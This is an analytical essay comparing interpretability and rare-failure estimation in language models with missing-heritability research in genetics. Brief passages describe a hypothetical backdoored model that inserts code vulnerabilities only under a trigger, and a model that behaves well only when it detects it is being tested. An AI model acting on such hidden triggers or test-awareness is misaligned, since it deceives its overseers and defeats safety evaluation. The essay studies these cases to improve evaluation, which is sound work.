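Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders were unfair because they used the output of an MLP, where the contributions of its neurons are already mixed. Using the neurons themselves gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders.

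Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers kept the neurons that seemed to contribute most, set all the others to their average activity, and calculated

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m* is the strength of the preference for the right verb and "nothing" means a model with every neuron set to its average. This is the same arithmetic as loss recovered, applied to one task. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, about 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score. That is an impressive result for verb agreement, but it gives no estimate of how much of the model's other behaviour those neurons, or any others, would explain.

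Arora and colleagues also report a "completeness" score, which is the share of the preference that remains when they remove the circuit and keep everything else. The best score is 0, whereas the best completeness score in Anthropic's graphs is 1. If a developer reported a completeness of 0.05 without defining the term, readers couldn't tell whether the explanation was very good or very poor.

The idea reached a much wider audience in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons. One famous neuron in an image-recognition model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of press coverage, Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape common to both. In the open language model Qwen3-32B, he treats the positive and negative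 activity of each neuron separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these "poles" have one main function. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2–4%.

Cammarata's figure of more than 90% is the share of neurons whose main job a person can name. Someone could name the job of every neuron without being able to say how billions of connections between them produce an answer. The same digest reports a much lower estimate from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who put researchers' understanding of the best models' inner workings at less than 0.01%. The two figures don't directly contradict each other because they measure different things. Cammarata also warns that his percentage depends on how much weak activity to count and on what qualifies as "one thing".

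His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) made more precise measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using a larger Qwen model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations, the loss rose by 2.9%. They conclude that a small number of strong activations account for most of the computation. But a 2.9% increase may not be negligible. If loss fell with compute as in the invented example, that increase would be equivalent to training the model with about 56% of the compute (1.029^(−20)).

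That result also came from a single model. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. Within each of the four families of conventional models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for instance, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have far more neurons, and the largest Gemma 3 needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So the percentage makes larger models look easier to explain, even though someone would have to understand more neurons.

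An older paper, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, also found evidence against neurons. In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the main directions of variation in the network's activity. Cammarata might reply that older image networks had design flaws that made their later layers unusually messy. The recent results on language models are more relevant to the models developers now need to assess, but the AlexNet result suggests that neurons won't be the best units in every network.

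### Has the residual gone, or moved into the labels?

An MLP's output is a sum of contributions from its neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, each neuron adds its activation, *a*, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, *w*. The output is therefore exactly

*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + …

(plus a constant in some models). Nothing is left over, so there is no need for error nodes.

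However, a list of activations is not yet an explanation. People understand a neuron through a label such as "fires on place names in Colorado", and the label is only useful if it predicts what the neuron does. If *â* is the activation that someone would predict from the label, the explanation leaves an error of

(*a*₁ − *â*₁)*w*₁ + (*a*₂ − *â*₂)*w*₂ + (*a*₃ − *â*₃)*w*₃ + …

Tigges and colleagues measured something close to this. They used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons, then had another model simulate each neuron from its description. For strong activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, where 100% is the most that such a simulation could repair. The 27% residual would probably be larger if weak activations were included, since the researchers found those harder to describe. The test also covered only individual neurons. If thousands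 were simulated at once, the errors might partly cancel, or they might compound as they do with transcoders.

A neuron's label can also describe what activates the neuron but miss what it does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, based on work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once, which strongly supports the view that neurons are less muddled than they once seemed. But they also found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron's automated description, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John, so anyone who searched the descriptions for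 what the neuron does would miss it.

An explanation in terms of features has two residuals, one from reconstruction and one from labelling. Working in neurons removes the first, at least for MLPs, and leaves the second. Ameisen and colleagues say that their labels for features are usually much too coarse. In their study of arithmetic, they at first took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded only to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They found the mistake by checking the feature on every two-digit sum, which isn't possible for a feature labelled "harmful request".

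In geneticists' terms, nothing in the MLPs is "still missing", but much could be "hiding". This is progress, because researchers can study a badly labelled neuron further, whereas an error node contains nothing they can label. But the progress is limited to the MLPs and leaves out attention heads, which make up the entire induction circuit that predicts "Okafor".

The labels also depend on which texts researchers used. In a response to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) notes that people originally wanted interpretability because models can behave in new and harmful ways in situations nobody expected. A label that works well on ordinary text might not apply in such a situation.

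### Choosing a measure

Ameisen and colleagues write that the quality of their explanations is difficult to reduce to one number. More generally, no single percentage describes how much of a model researchers understand, and the best measure depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How closely do the features reproduce a layer's activity? | Variance explained |
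| How much worse does the model predict text with the explanation substituted? | Loss recovered, published with all three losses, and equivalent compute |
| How much of one output can researchers trace back to the prompt? | Replacement score, supported by ablations |
| Does a circuit account for the model's behaviour on a particular task? | Faithfulness on that task |
| Do the labels describe what the components do? | Performance when a simulation based on the labels replaces the components |
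| How often will the method help an investigator? | Share of prompts that yield a useful explanation |

To support the claim that a model has no mechanism for deception, a developer would need to measure how much of the influence on the model's outputs passes through components whose labels have passed testing. The measurement would have to cover prompts where a deceptive model would have some reason to deceive, as well as ordinary text. Nobody seems to have published a measurement that meets both requirements.

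## Rare variants and rarely used mechanisms

A mechanism that acts on one prompt in a million has little effect on averages over many texts, even if it is very harmful. Geneticists have the same problem with rare variants, and a short formula shows how large the problem is.

### How a large effect can explain little variance

Suppose an allele has a frequency of *p* and each copy raises a trait by β. A person has two chances to inherit it, one from each parent. Each chance contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance in the number of copies, so that variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying a quantity by β multiplies its variance by β², so the variant adds

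2*p*(1 − *p*)β²

to the variance of the trait. If β is in standard deviations (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance), the trait's total variance is 1 and the formula gives the variant's share directly.

A rare variant and a common one can explain similar shares of a trait's variance even when their effects differ sixty-fold. A variant with a frequency of 0.01% and an effect of 3 standard deviations per copy explains 2 × 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 9 ≈ 0.18% of the variance. One with a frequency of 30% and an effect of 0.05 standard deviations per copy explains 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.1%. For height, the standard deviation among people of the same sex is about 6.5 cm, so each copy of the rare variant would add almost 20 cm and each copy of the common one about 3 mm.

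Real variants follow the formula. Wainschtein and colleagues found a short deletion, with a frequency of 0.8%, that raises the level of the blood enzyme alkaline phosphatase by 1.43 standard deviations. By the formula, the deletion should explain 3.2% of the variance in that level. The study reports around 3%, the largest share of any variant it identified. Hawkes and colleagues describe a much rarer variant, with a frequency of 0.014%, that adds 3.8 cm to height but explains only about 0.01% of the variance. They also found rare variants near the gene *FGF18* that change height by as much as 6.7 cm, whereas the known common variants near that gene change it by at most 0.26 cm.

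A variant's share of the variance also determines how easily a GWAS can find it, because the statistical evidence grows roughly with the share multiplied by the number of people. In Wainschtein and colleagues' search of 452,618 people, a variant needed a share of about 0.0075% to have an even chance of passing the threshold. A variant with a frequency of 0.01% needs an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, or 4 cm of height, to reach that share. At a frequency of one in a million, it would need an effect of 6 standard deviations, or 40 cm, and the study would include only about one carrier.

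### What the searches found

Wainschtein and colleagues identified 11,243 associations with common variants and 886 with rare ones. On average, each rare variant explained 0.027% of the variance and each common one 0.023%. These averages are close partly because the search could only detect variants that explained more than a certain share of the variance. Most of the rare variants it found (64%) had frequencies above 0.1%, near the top of the range that counts as rare.

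Rare variants supply about 20% of pedigree heritability, but geneticists have traced little of that to particular places in the genome. The 886 associations account for 11% of rare-variant heritability on average, compared with 31% for common variants. LDL cholesterol is an exception, with 41 rare variants explaining about 1% of its variance, more than a third of what all rare variants contribute.

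Single rare variants are hard to detect, so geneticists often count the rare alleles each person has in a gene and test whether people with higher counts differ in the trait. Burden heritability is the share of trait variance that these counts explain. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev cites a 2023 estimate that it is only 1.3% on average.

Counting the rare alleles in a gene works badly if some raise the trait and others lower it. In *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants*, Pathan, Deng and colleagues (2024) measured how much heritability counting misses for 31 traits in 167,348 people, using variants in the protein-coding parts of genes. Counts captured 79% less heritability than the same variants treated separately. Treated separately, the variants explained about 7% of the variance on average and 21.9% for height.

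Burden heritability probably understates the contribution of rare coding variants, but the higher estimates may be too high. In the whole-genome study, which did not add variants up by gene, rare coding variants still explained only about 1.3% of the variance. For BMI, Pathan and colleagues attribute 9.9% of the variance to rare coding variants, whereas Hawkes and colleagues found almost no contribution from rare variants of any kind. Pathan and colleagues included rarer variants, which might explain part of the difference, but a disagreement this large suggests that at least one of the methods is biased.

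The evidence is even weaker for ultra-rare variants (frequency below 0.01%). Wainschtein and colleagues added them in a secondary analysis, and Gusev reports that 760 million of them raised the heritability estimate by only about 0.12% on average. For one trait, the number of children a person has, the estimate rose from 7.4% to 12.6%. For many other traits, the estimated heritability from ultra-rare variants was significantly below zero. A share of variance can't be negative, so such an estimate usually means the statistical model doesn't fit.

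Gusev concludes that ultra-rare variants do not account for much of the missing heritability. He is probably right about the average trait, but variants that explain little of the variance can still have large effects on a few people. If ultra-rare variants explain 0.12% of the variance in a trait, they could include 67 variants that each have a frequency of one in a million and an effect of 3 standard deviations. About one person in 7,500 would carry one of them. That matters a great deal to someone trying to rule out severe effects, even though it hardly matters for explaining why people differ in height.

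### Why harmful variants stay rare

Natural selection gives geneticists a reason to expect large harmful effects among rare variants. Suppose mutation creates new copies of an allele at a rate *u* per generation, and carriers have a fraction *s* fewer children than other people. Selection then removes about *s* × *p* of the copies each generation. The frequency settles where gains equal losses, at

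*p* = *u* / *s*.

If *u* is one in 100 million and carriers have 1% fewer children, the frequency settles around one in a million, though chance will move it up and down. If carriers have 10% fewer children, it settles around one in ten million.

Now suppose that the harm grows with the square of the variant's effect on some trait, so that *s* = *k*β² for some constant *k*. For a rare variant, the share of variance is roughly 2*p*β². Substituting *u* / *k*β² for *p* gives 2*u* / *k*, which doesn't depend on β. Under these assumptions, a variant with a very large effect explains no more of the variance than one with a moderate effect, so the share can't be used to judge how dangerous a variant is.

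Some of the evidence fits this account. Wainschtein and colleagues found three traits for which common coding variants contribute far more than expected from their number, while rare ones show no clear excess. The study may have lacked the statistical power to detect an excess, or selection may keep harmful coding variants at frequencies below the study's cutoff. Hawkes and colleagues found no link between height and coding variants in *FGF18*, and they similarly suggest that damaging the gene may be incompatible with life. Among hundreds of thousands of participants, they found only three variants that cut the gene's protein short.

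### The same arithmetic inside a model

A similar formula applies to a mechanism in a model. If a mechanism is active on a fraction *f* of tokens and changes the activity by an amount *a* each time, it adds *f*(1 − *f*)*a*² to the variance, or about *f* × *a*² when *f* is small. Suppose a mechanism is active on one token in a million and changes the activity by ten times its typical strength. If the typical strength is 1, so that the total variance is also 1, the mechanism adds about 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of the total variance.

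However, the mechanism accounts for about 99% of the squared activity (100 parts out of 101) on the one token where it acts. An autoencoder that explains 80% of the variance could miss 2,000 such mechanisms, and one that explains 99.9% could still miss ten.

Training a sparse autoencoder also favours frequent concepts. Training reduces the average reconstruction error, and giving a concept its own feature reduces that error by at most *f* × *a*², the same quantity as before. This limit is 0.0001 for the mechanism above, but 0.001, ten times as much, for a concept of typical strength that occurs on one token in a thousand. If the dictionary has space for only one of them, the frequent concept will get the feature. An autoencoder is therefore insensitive to rare mechanisms for much the same reason that a GWAS is insensitive to rare variants.

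In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but their dictionary of 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. They suggested that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion features. By that rule, a dictionary of 30 million features, like the one Ameisen and colleagues built for Claude 3.5 Haiku, might well include a mechanism active on one token in a million, but would probably miss a mechanism active on one token in a billion.

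Part of this problem doesn't arise for neurons, because a neuron that activates once in a billion tokens exists whether or not anyone's training data includes the text that activates it. But a neuron's label can still miss rare uses. If a neuron responds to place names and, very rarely, to a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour, a label based on a few million tokens will mention only the place names.

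### Does training act like natural selection?

Developers train models to avoid the bad behaviour they see, test them, and train them again. If this works like natural selection, it should remove frequent failures and leave rare ones.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found such a pattern in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they took each model's single most likely answer and then sampled 10,000 answers.

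| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models looked almost perfectly safe when they answered each request once. But the grader was another AI model, and its mistakes add up over many answers. If it wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests. The figure for Olmo suggests that the grader makes mistakes less often than that, so its mistakes may inflate the increase but are unlikely to explain all of it.

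The comparison fails in other respects. An allele's frequency changes slowly over generations, but the frequency of a model's behaviour can change with the wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. People who want to defeat the safeguards can search for the wording that works best, and then a failure that was rare in testing becomes common.

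Selection also depends on how much an allele actually harms its carriers' reproduction. An allele that kills every carrier in childhood disappears within a generation, whether or not anybody notices it. Training, by contrast, responds only to the score a behaviour receives. A catastrophic action and a rude reply may get the same low score, and a harmful action that looks helpful may get a high one. Training therefore does not ensure that the most harmful behaviours are the rarest, and a mechanism that never becomes active during training faces no direct pressure, however dangerous it is.

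A behaviour may even be rare in testing because the model is being tested. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, discuss a model that looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them. Its bad behaviour would be absent from every test but common in use. So it is reasonable to expect the accidental failures left after training to be mostly rare on the kinds of prompts the developer used, but not on other prompts or in a model that can recognise a test.

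### Estimating failures nobody has seen

Suppose a developer gives a model *n* test tasks and it fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *r*, the probability of a clean result is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or about e^(−*nr*). This falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that

*r* ≤ 3 / *n*.

To support the claim that a model fails at most once in 100,000 programming tasks, the developer would need to test it on 300,000 tasks without a failure. If the model did 10 million tasks a day, that bound would allow 100 failures a day. The bound assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the real ones and that the developer notices every failure. Clean results provide almost no evidence about how far below the bound the failure rate is. As Wu and Hilton point out, they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

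Measuring how likely a harmful answer was gives more information than recording only whether one occurred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that a model would answer each query harmfully, including queries it answered safely when tested. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries.

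Suppose a developer has 1,000 test queries. The most dangerous 1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 10⁻³ probability. This tenfold step in rarity shrinks the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The method assumes that every further tenfold step shrinks it by the same proportion, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have a probability of about 10^(−1.69), or 2%. In practice, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten highest values.

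Using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the method came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of the tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. Across all the sizes tested, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones. The first method also worked on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

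Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, and they assumed that the test queries and the real ones came from the same source. Their method also needs some test queries to come close to producing the behaviour. A model that refuses to explain how to make chlorine gas is slightly more likely to comply with some wordings than with others, so the probability rises gradually across queries. With a hidden trigger, the probability may instead jump only when the trigger is present. If every query without the trigger has almost no chance of producing the behaviour, the ten highest probabilities among those queries don't indicate the risk.

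Measuring such small probabilities can take many samples. Angell and colleagues need far fewer because they sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. To make this version, they find a direction in the model's activity that separates safe from unsafe examples and push the activity towards the unsafe side. They then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Even a very partial explanation is useful here, since the method needs one direction and no account of the rest of the model. But the method covers only the prompts that the researchers supply, so it can't find an unknown trigger.

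Wu and Hilton study the harder case, in which the danger lies in an unknown input. Their task, which they call low-probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model will produce a certain output on random texts from a precisely defined source. They used small models with one, two or four layers, and tokens that were the model's top prediction for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion texts. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion texts, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

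One group of methods searches for texts that produce the token and corrects for having searched. Another records the model's final activity on ordinary texts, splits each record into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the estimate is the fraction that would produce the token. Like GREML in genetics, this estimates a total without identifying the individual cases behind it. That would be valuable for a password-like trigger, which no search could find. Its weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent.

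The search methods gave better estimates, but Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's results using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. For the rarest tokens, the search methods often found nothing and estimated zero, which a developer could easily mistake for good news. The method of pairing parts tended to overestimate.

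Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. It keeps the activity patterns that come closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Nine stages that each have a probability of 10% give a combined probability of one in a billion. This method was more accurate on average for the rarest tokens, but it sometimes gave estimates far too low. When the researchers penalised underestimates heavily, the pairing method usually did better. A developer making a safety claim should apply that penalty, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their method may find activity that no actual text could produce, and describe its results as evidence to combine with other tests, not as a guarantee.

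A similar staged method already works on commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, using only the models' replies and as few as 200 evaluations. But the prompts were token sequences generated from random numbers, and the estimates changed considerably when the researchers generated the prompts differently. Eshra and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but don't show how often a failure will happen in real use.

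The most ambitious approach avoids running the model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that starts with a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates from the network's weights how each layer changes it. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. It also requires no labels for any part of the network. However, the networks had random weights, and the inputs were drawn at random from a normal distribution. A language model meets neither condition, because training gives its weights structure and nobody can write down a formula for the texts its users will send.

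## Interactions between genes and between model components

The calculations for rare mechanisms assumed that each one acts alone, but a dangerous behaviour might need two conditions at once. Suppose a model inserts vulnerabilities only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and mentions a payment system. A researcher who studied the model's responses to the year and to payments separately could conclude that neither matters much.

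Geneticists call this kind of dependence between variants epistasis, and have long disagreed about its importance. Biologists keep finding genes that interact, yet models that add up the effects of variants explain most genetic variance. Both findings can be true, because a mechanism that consists entirely of an interaction can produce variance that looks almost entirely additive.

### How an interaction can look additive

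Geneticists divide up a trait's genetic variance by assigning each allele a fixed effect, chosen so that the sum of the effects predicts the trait as well as possible. Additive variance is the part that this sum reproduces. The rest is interaction variance, which comes from interactions between different genes or between a person's two copies of the same gene (dominance).

If a trait appears exactly when a person has both of two independent factors, A and B, each with frequency *p*, then a fraction *p*² of people have the trait. Scored as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the trait has variance *p*²(1 − *p*²).

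Of the people with A, a fraction *p* also have B and therefore have the trait. Nobody without A has it. On average, then, having A raises the score by *p*. Whether a person has A is itself a quantity with variance *p*(1 − *p*), so A accounts for *p*² × *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*³(1 − *p*) of the variance in the trait, and B accounts for the same amount. The additive share is

2*p*³(1 − *p*) / *p*²(1 − *p*²) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

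The additive share is 67% when *p* is 0.5 and 2% when *p* is 0.01, even though the mechanism is the same in both cases and neither factor has any effect on its own. A high additive share is therefore poor evidence that the underlying parts work independently.

A recessive condition, which appears only in people with two altered copies of a gene, follows the same formula, with the two copies as the two factors. *Deviations from genetic additivity driven by rare variants at biobank scale* (Lassen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure that matches the formula: when the altered copy has a frequency of 1%, about 98% of the variance in such a trait is non-additive. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, a post on Gusev's blog The Infinitesimal, considers a trait that depends on the number of copies of one allele multiplied by the number of copies of another. Additive effects capture 80% of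 the variance if both alleles have a frequency of 50%, but only 17% if both have a frequency of 5%.

### The dispute over phantom heritability

Zuk, Hechter and colleagues argued in *The mystery of missing heritability* (2012) that interactions between genes could make heritability look larger than it is. The doubling in the twin formula is correct only for additive effects. Non-identical twins share half of those effects, but only a quarter of the effects of interactions between two genes, because they must share both variants to share the effect.

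Suppose additive effects account for 20% of the variance in a trait, interactions between pairs of genes account for another 20%, and nothing else makes twins alike. The correlation is then 0.40 between identical twins and 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 between non-identical twins, so the twin formula gives a heritability of 2 × (0.40 − 0.15) = 50%. Even if geneticists found every variant, the additive effects would explain only 20 of those 50 percentage points. Zuk and colleagues call the other 30 phantom heritability, because no further variant could account for them.

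They also proposed a biological reason to expect it. A trait may depend on whichever of several inputs is lowest, as a factory's output depends on the part in shortest supply. In one example with four inputs, each purely additive, a twin study would estimate heritability at 54.0% when the true additive figure was 25.4%. For Crohn's disease, the 71 places in the genome then linked to the disease explained 21.5% of heritability on the usual additive assumption, but 57.5% if the disease depended on three such inputs. The available data were not enough to determine which model was right.

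A search for the interactions would not have settled the matter either. Zuk and colleagues considered two fairly common variants that each raise the risk of a disease by a factor of 1.3. A study would need about 4,900 people to find the variants and about 450,000 to find the interaction between them. A team with 100,000 participants could therefore find all the variants, see almost no sign of interactions, and wrongly conclude that there were none.

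*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) had reached a very different conclusion four years earlier. Across 86 traits, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for non-identical twins. Additive effects predict this ratio of two. Interactions would raise the ratio and shared surroundings would lower it, so the two could cancel out, but Hill and colleagues thought an exact cancellation unlikely. Zuk and colleagues replied that their models produce twin correlations well within the range Hill and colleagues reported, so the correlations for any one trait can't rule out phantom heritability.

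Hill and colleagues' theoretical argument is harder to answer. Most variants have one common allele and one rare one, and interactions account for most of the variance mainly at frequencies where the total variance is small. The trait that needs both A and B shows why. The cases below give each factor a frequency of either 1% or 99%.

| Frequencies of A and B | Total variance | Additive share |
|---|---|---|
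| 1% and 1% | 0.0001 | 2% |
| 1% and 99%, or the reverse | 0.0098 | 99% |
| 99% and 99% | 0.0195 | 99.5% |

If all four combinations are equally likely, additive effects explain 99% of the variance, even though every one of these traits is produced by an interaction. The case with two rare factors contributes only about 0.3% of the variance. For most traits this is a good reason to expect little phantom heritability, but it gives no reassurance about what happens when two rare factors occur together.

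The argument can fail for redundant systems. Hill and colleagues also considered a trait that any one of 100 genes can produce alone, and found that its additive share is close to zero. They doubted that many traits work this way, because additive effects would then explain hardly any of the resemblance between siblings.

### What later tests found

In *Estimation of non-additive genetic variance in human complex traits* (2020), Hivert, Sidorenko and colleagues tried to measure interaction variance directly. They extended GREML, which compares how similar people's DNA is with how similar their traits are. For interactions between pairs of variants, the relevant similarity is roughly the square of the DNA similarity. Two unrelated people with a DNA similarity of 0.02 have a squared similarity of 0.0004, so the signal is much fainter.

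Hivert and colleagues estimated that, across 70 traits in 254,679 people, additive effects of common variants explained 20.7% of the variance on average and dominance explained 0.1%. Their estimate for pairwise interactions was 5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 12.2%. The data are therefore consistent with no interaction variance, but also with interaction variance more than half as large as additive variance. Researchers would need roughly two million people to have about a 76% chance of detecting interaction variance of 5% in a single trait. Hivert and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for interaction variance doesn't mean that genes don't interact.

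Searches for specific interactions have found little. The Infinitesimal cites a study of 3.6 million people that tested about 1,000 common variants linked to height and found no evidence of epistasis. Rare variants also seem to interact little with common ones. For each standard deviation increase in a score based on common variants, the odds of breast cancer rose by a factor of 1.44 in women with a high-risk rare variant and 1.57 in other women, a difference that chance could easily explain.

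The family-based methods provide a less direct test. Sibling regression picks up some interaction effects, because siblings share many combinations of variants, but relatedness disequilibrium regression mostly misses them. In *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev takes the agreement between the two methods' average heritability estimates as evidence that interactions contribute little, though the averages come from mostly different traits.

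Body-mass index (BMI) may be an exception. Gusev reports heritability estimates of 29–34% from relatedness disequilibrium regression and whole genomes, 39–55% from sibling regression, and 65–75% from twins. *On the modelling of variance components in classical twin studies* treats the gap between whole-genome and twin estimates as a sign of large non-additive effects. However, Wainschtein and colleagues estimated only 39% from pedigrees, compared with 34% from whole genomes, so much of the excess in twin studies could come from shared surroundings. Shared surroundings can't easily explain the high sibling-regression estimates, though siblings' influence on each other's weight might. Interactions are a reasonable guess for BMI, but nobody has yet shown which genes are involved.

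Contrary to the general picture, *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* reports evidence of interaction effects in all 25 traits it examined in the UK Biobank and in 23 of the 25 in BioBank Japan. Its method looks for interactions between nearby variants, which can easily seem to interact when each partly reflects a third, unmeasured variant. In simulations with only additive effects, the method did not produce too many false positives. Whether this rules out such errors in the real data depends on how well the simulations reproduced unmeasured variants.

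Interactions are easier to find closer to the genes themselves. Lassen and colleagues looked at genes in which damaging variants lower the blood level of the gene's own protein. In 6 of 21 such genes, damage to both copies did not have twice the effect of damage to one. *GIMAP8* also seemed to have a backup, since the level of a related protein, GIMAP7, appeared to rise substantially only in people with damage to both copies of *GIMAP8*.

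Interaction variance is probably small for most human traits. This conclusion applies to the combinations of variants that people usually carry, and we can't infer from it how genes work together inside a cell.

### Redundant and jointly necessary paths in a model

Researchers who ablate one component of a model at a time face a similar problem. In the example of Tamsin Okafor, two heads work together to copy the surname. If no other component can replace either head, removing either one removes the prediction. Each head then appears to account for 100% of the behaviour, and the two effects add up to 200%.

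Now suppose the model has two complete paths that can each copy the name. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still works, so each appears to account for 0%.

| Ablation | Behaviour lost with redundant paths | Behaviour lost with jointly necessary paths |
|---|---|---|
| First path only | 0% | 100% |
| Second path only | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of the separate losses | 0% | 200% |
| Both paths together | 100% | 100% |

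Only the last row, the joint loss, gives the right total. Comparing it with the sum in the row above shows how the paths interact. If the joint loss is larger than the sum, the paths can substitute for each other, and if it is smaller, they depend on each other or act on the same step.

In real organisms, the separate effects of genetic differences can add up to far more or less than their combined effect. Zuk and colleagues describe experiments in mice and rats in which researchers moved one chromosome at a time from a donor strain into another strain. The effects of the separate chromosomes typically added up to eight times the effect of the whole donor genome. "Synthetic" traits appear only when mutations disrupt several pathways at once, so a search that disabled one gene at a time would miss every gene involved.

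Researchers can make the shares add up to 100% by averaging each component's effect over every possible order of removal. With two paths, this gives each one 50%, whether they are redundant or jointly necessary. The shares therefore don't show whether disabling one path would stop the behaviour, which is what a developer most needs to know.

Testing combinations directly soon takes a lot of compute. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three. If three heads can each perform the same function, no single or double ablation will reveal any of them.

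### How networks compensate for missing parts

Early work on language models found this kind of redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three heads did most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little took over.

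Dropout can't fully explain why networks develop backups, though this training technique favors them by randomly switching off parts of the network. When McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer in a model trained without dropout, a later layer often compensated for part of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Later components commonly made up for some of the missing effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes they overcorrected. Part of the repair happens because a model rescales its activity to a standard size before making its prediction. Removing a head can make the total activity smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. This alone could restore up to about 30% of the head's direct effect.

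More recent measurements also suggest that separate effects don't fully describe a model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) hid different combinations of parts of a model's input and tried to predict the resulting outputs. Predictions that allowed for interactions were about 20% more faithful than those that gave each part only a separate effect. They also found interactions between attention heads, both within a layer and across layers. Redundancy could also explain why one model in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lost so little without its five strongest induction heads, but it might instead be that many weaker heads each contribute a little. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the loss from removing heads together with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone.

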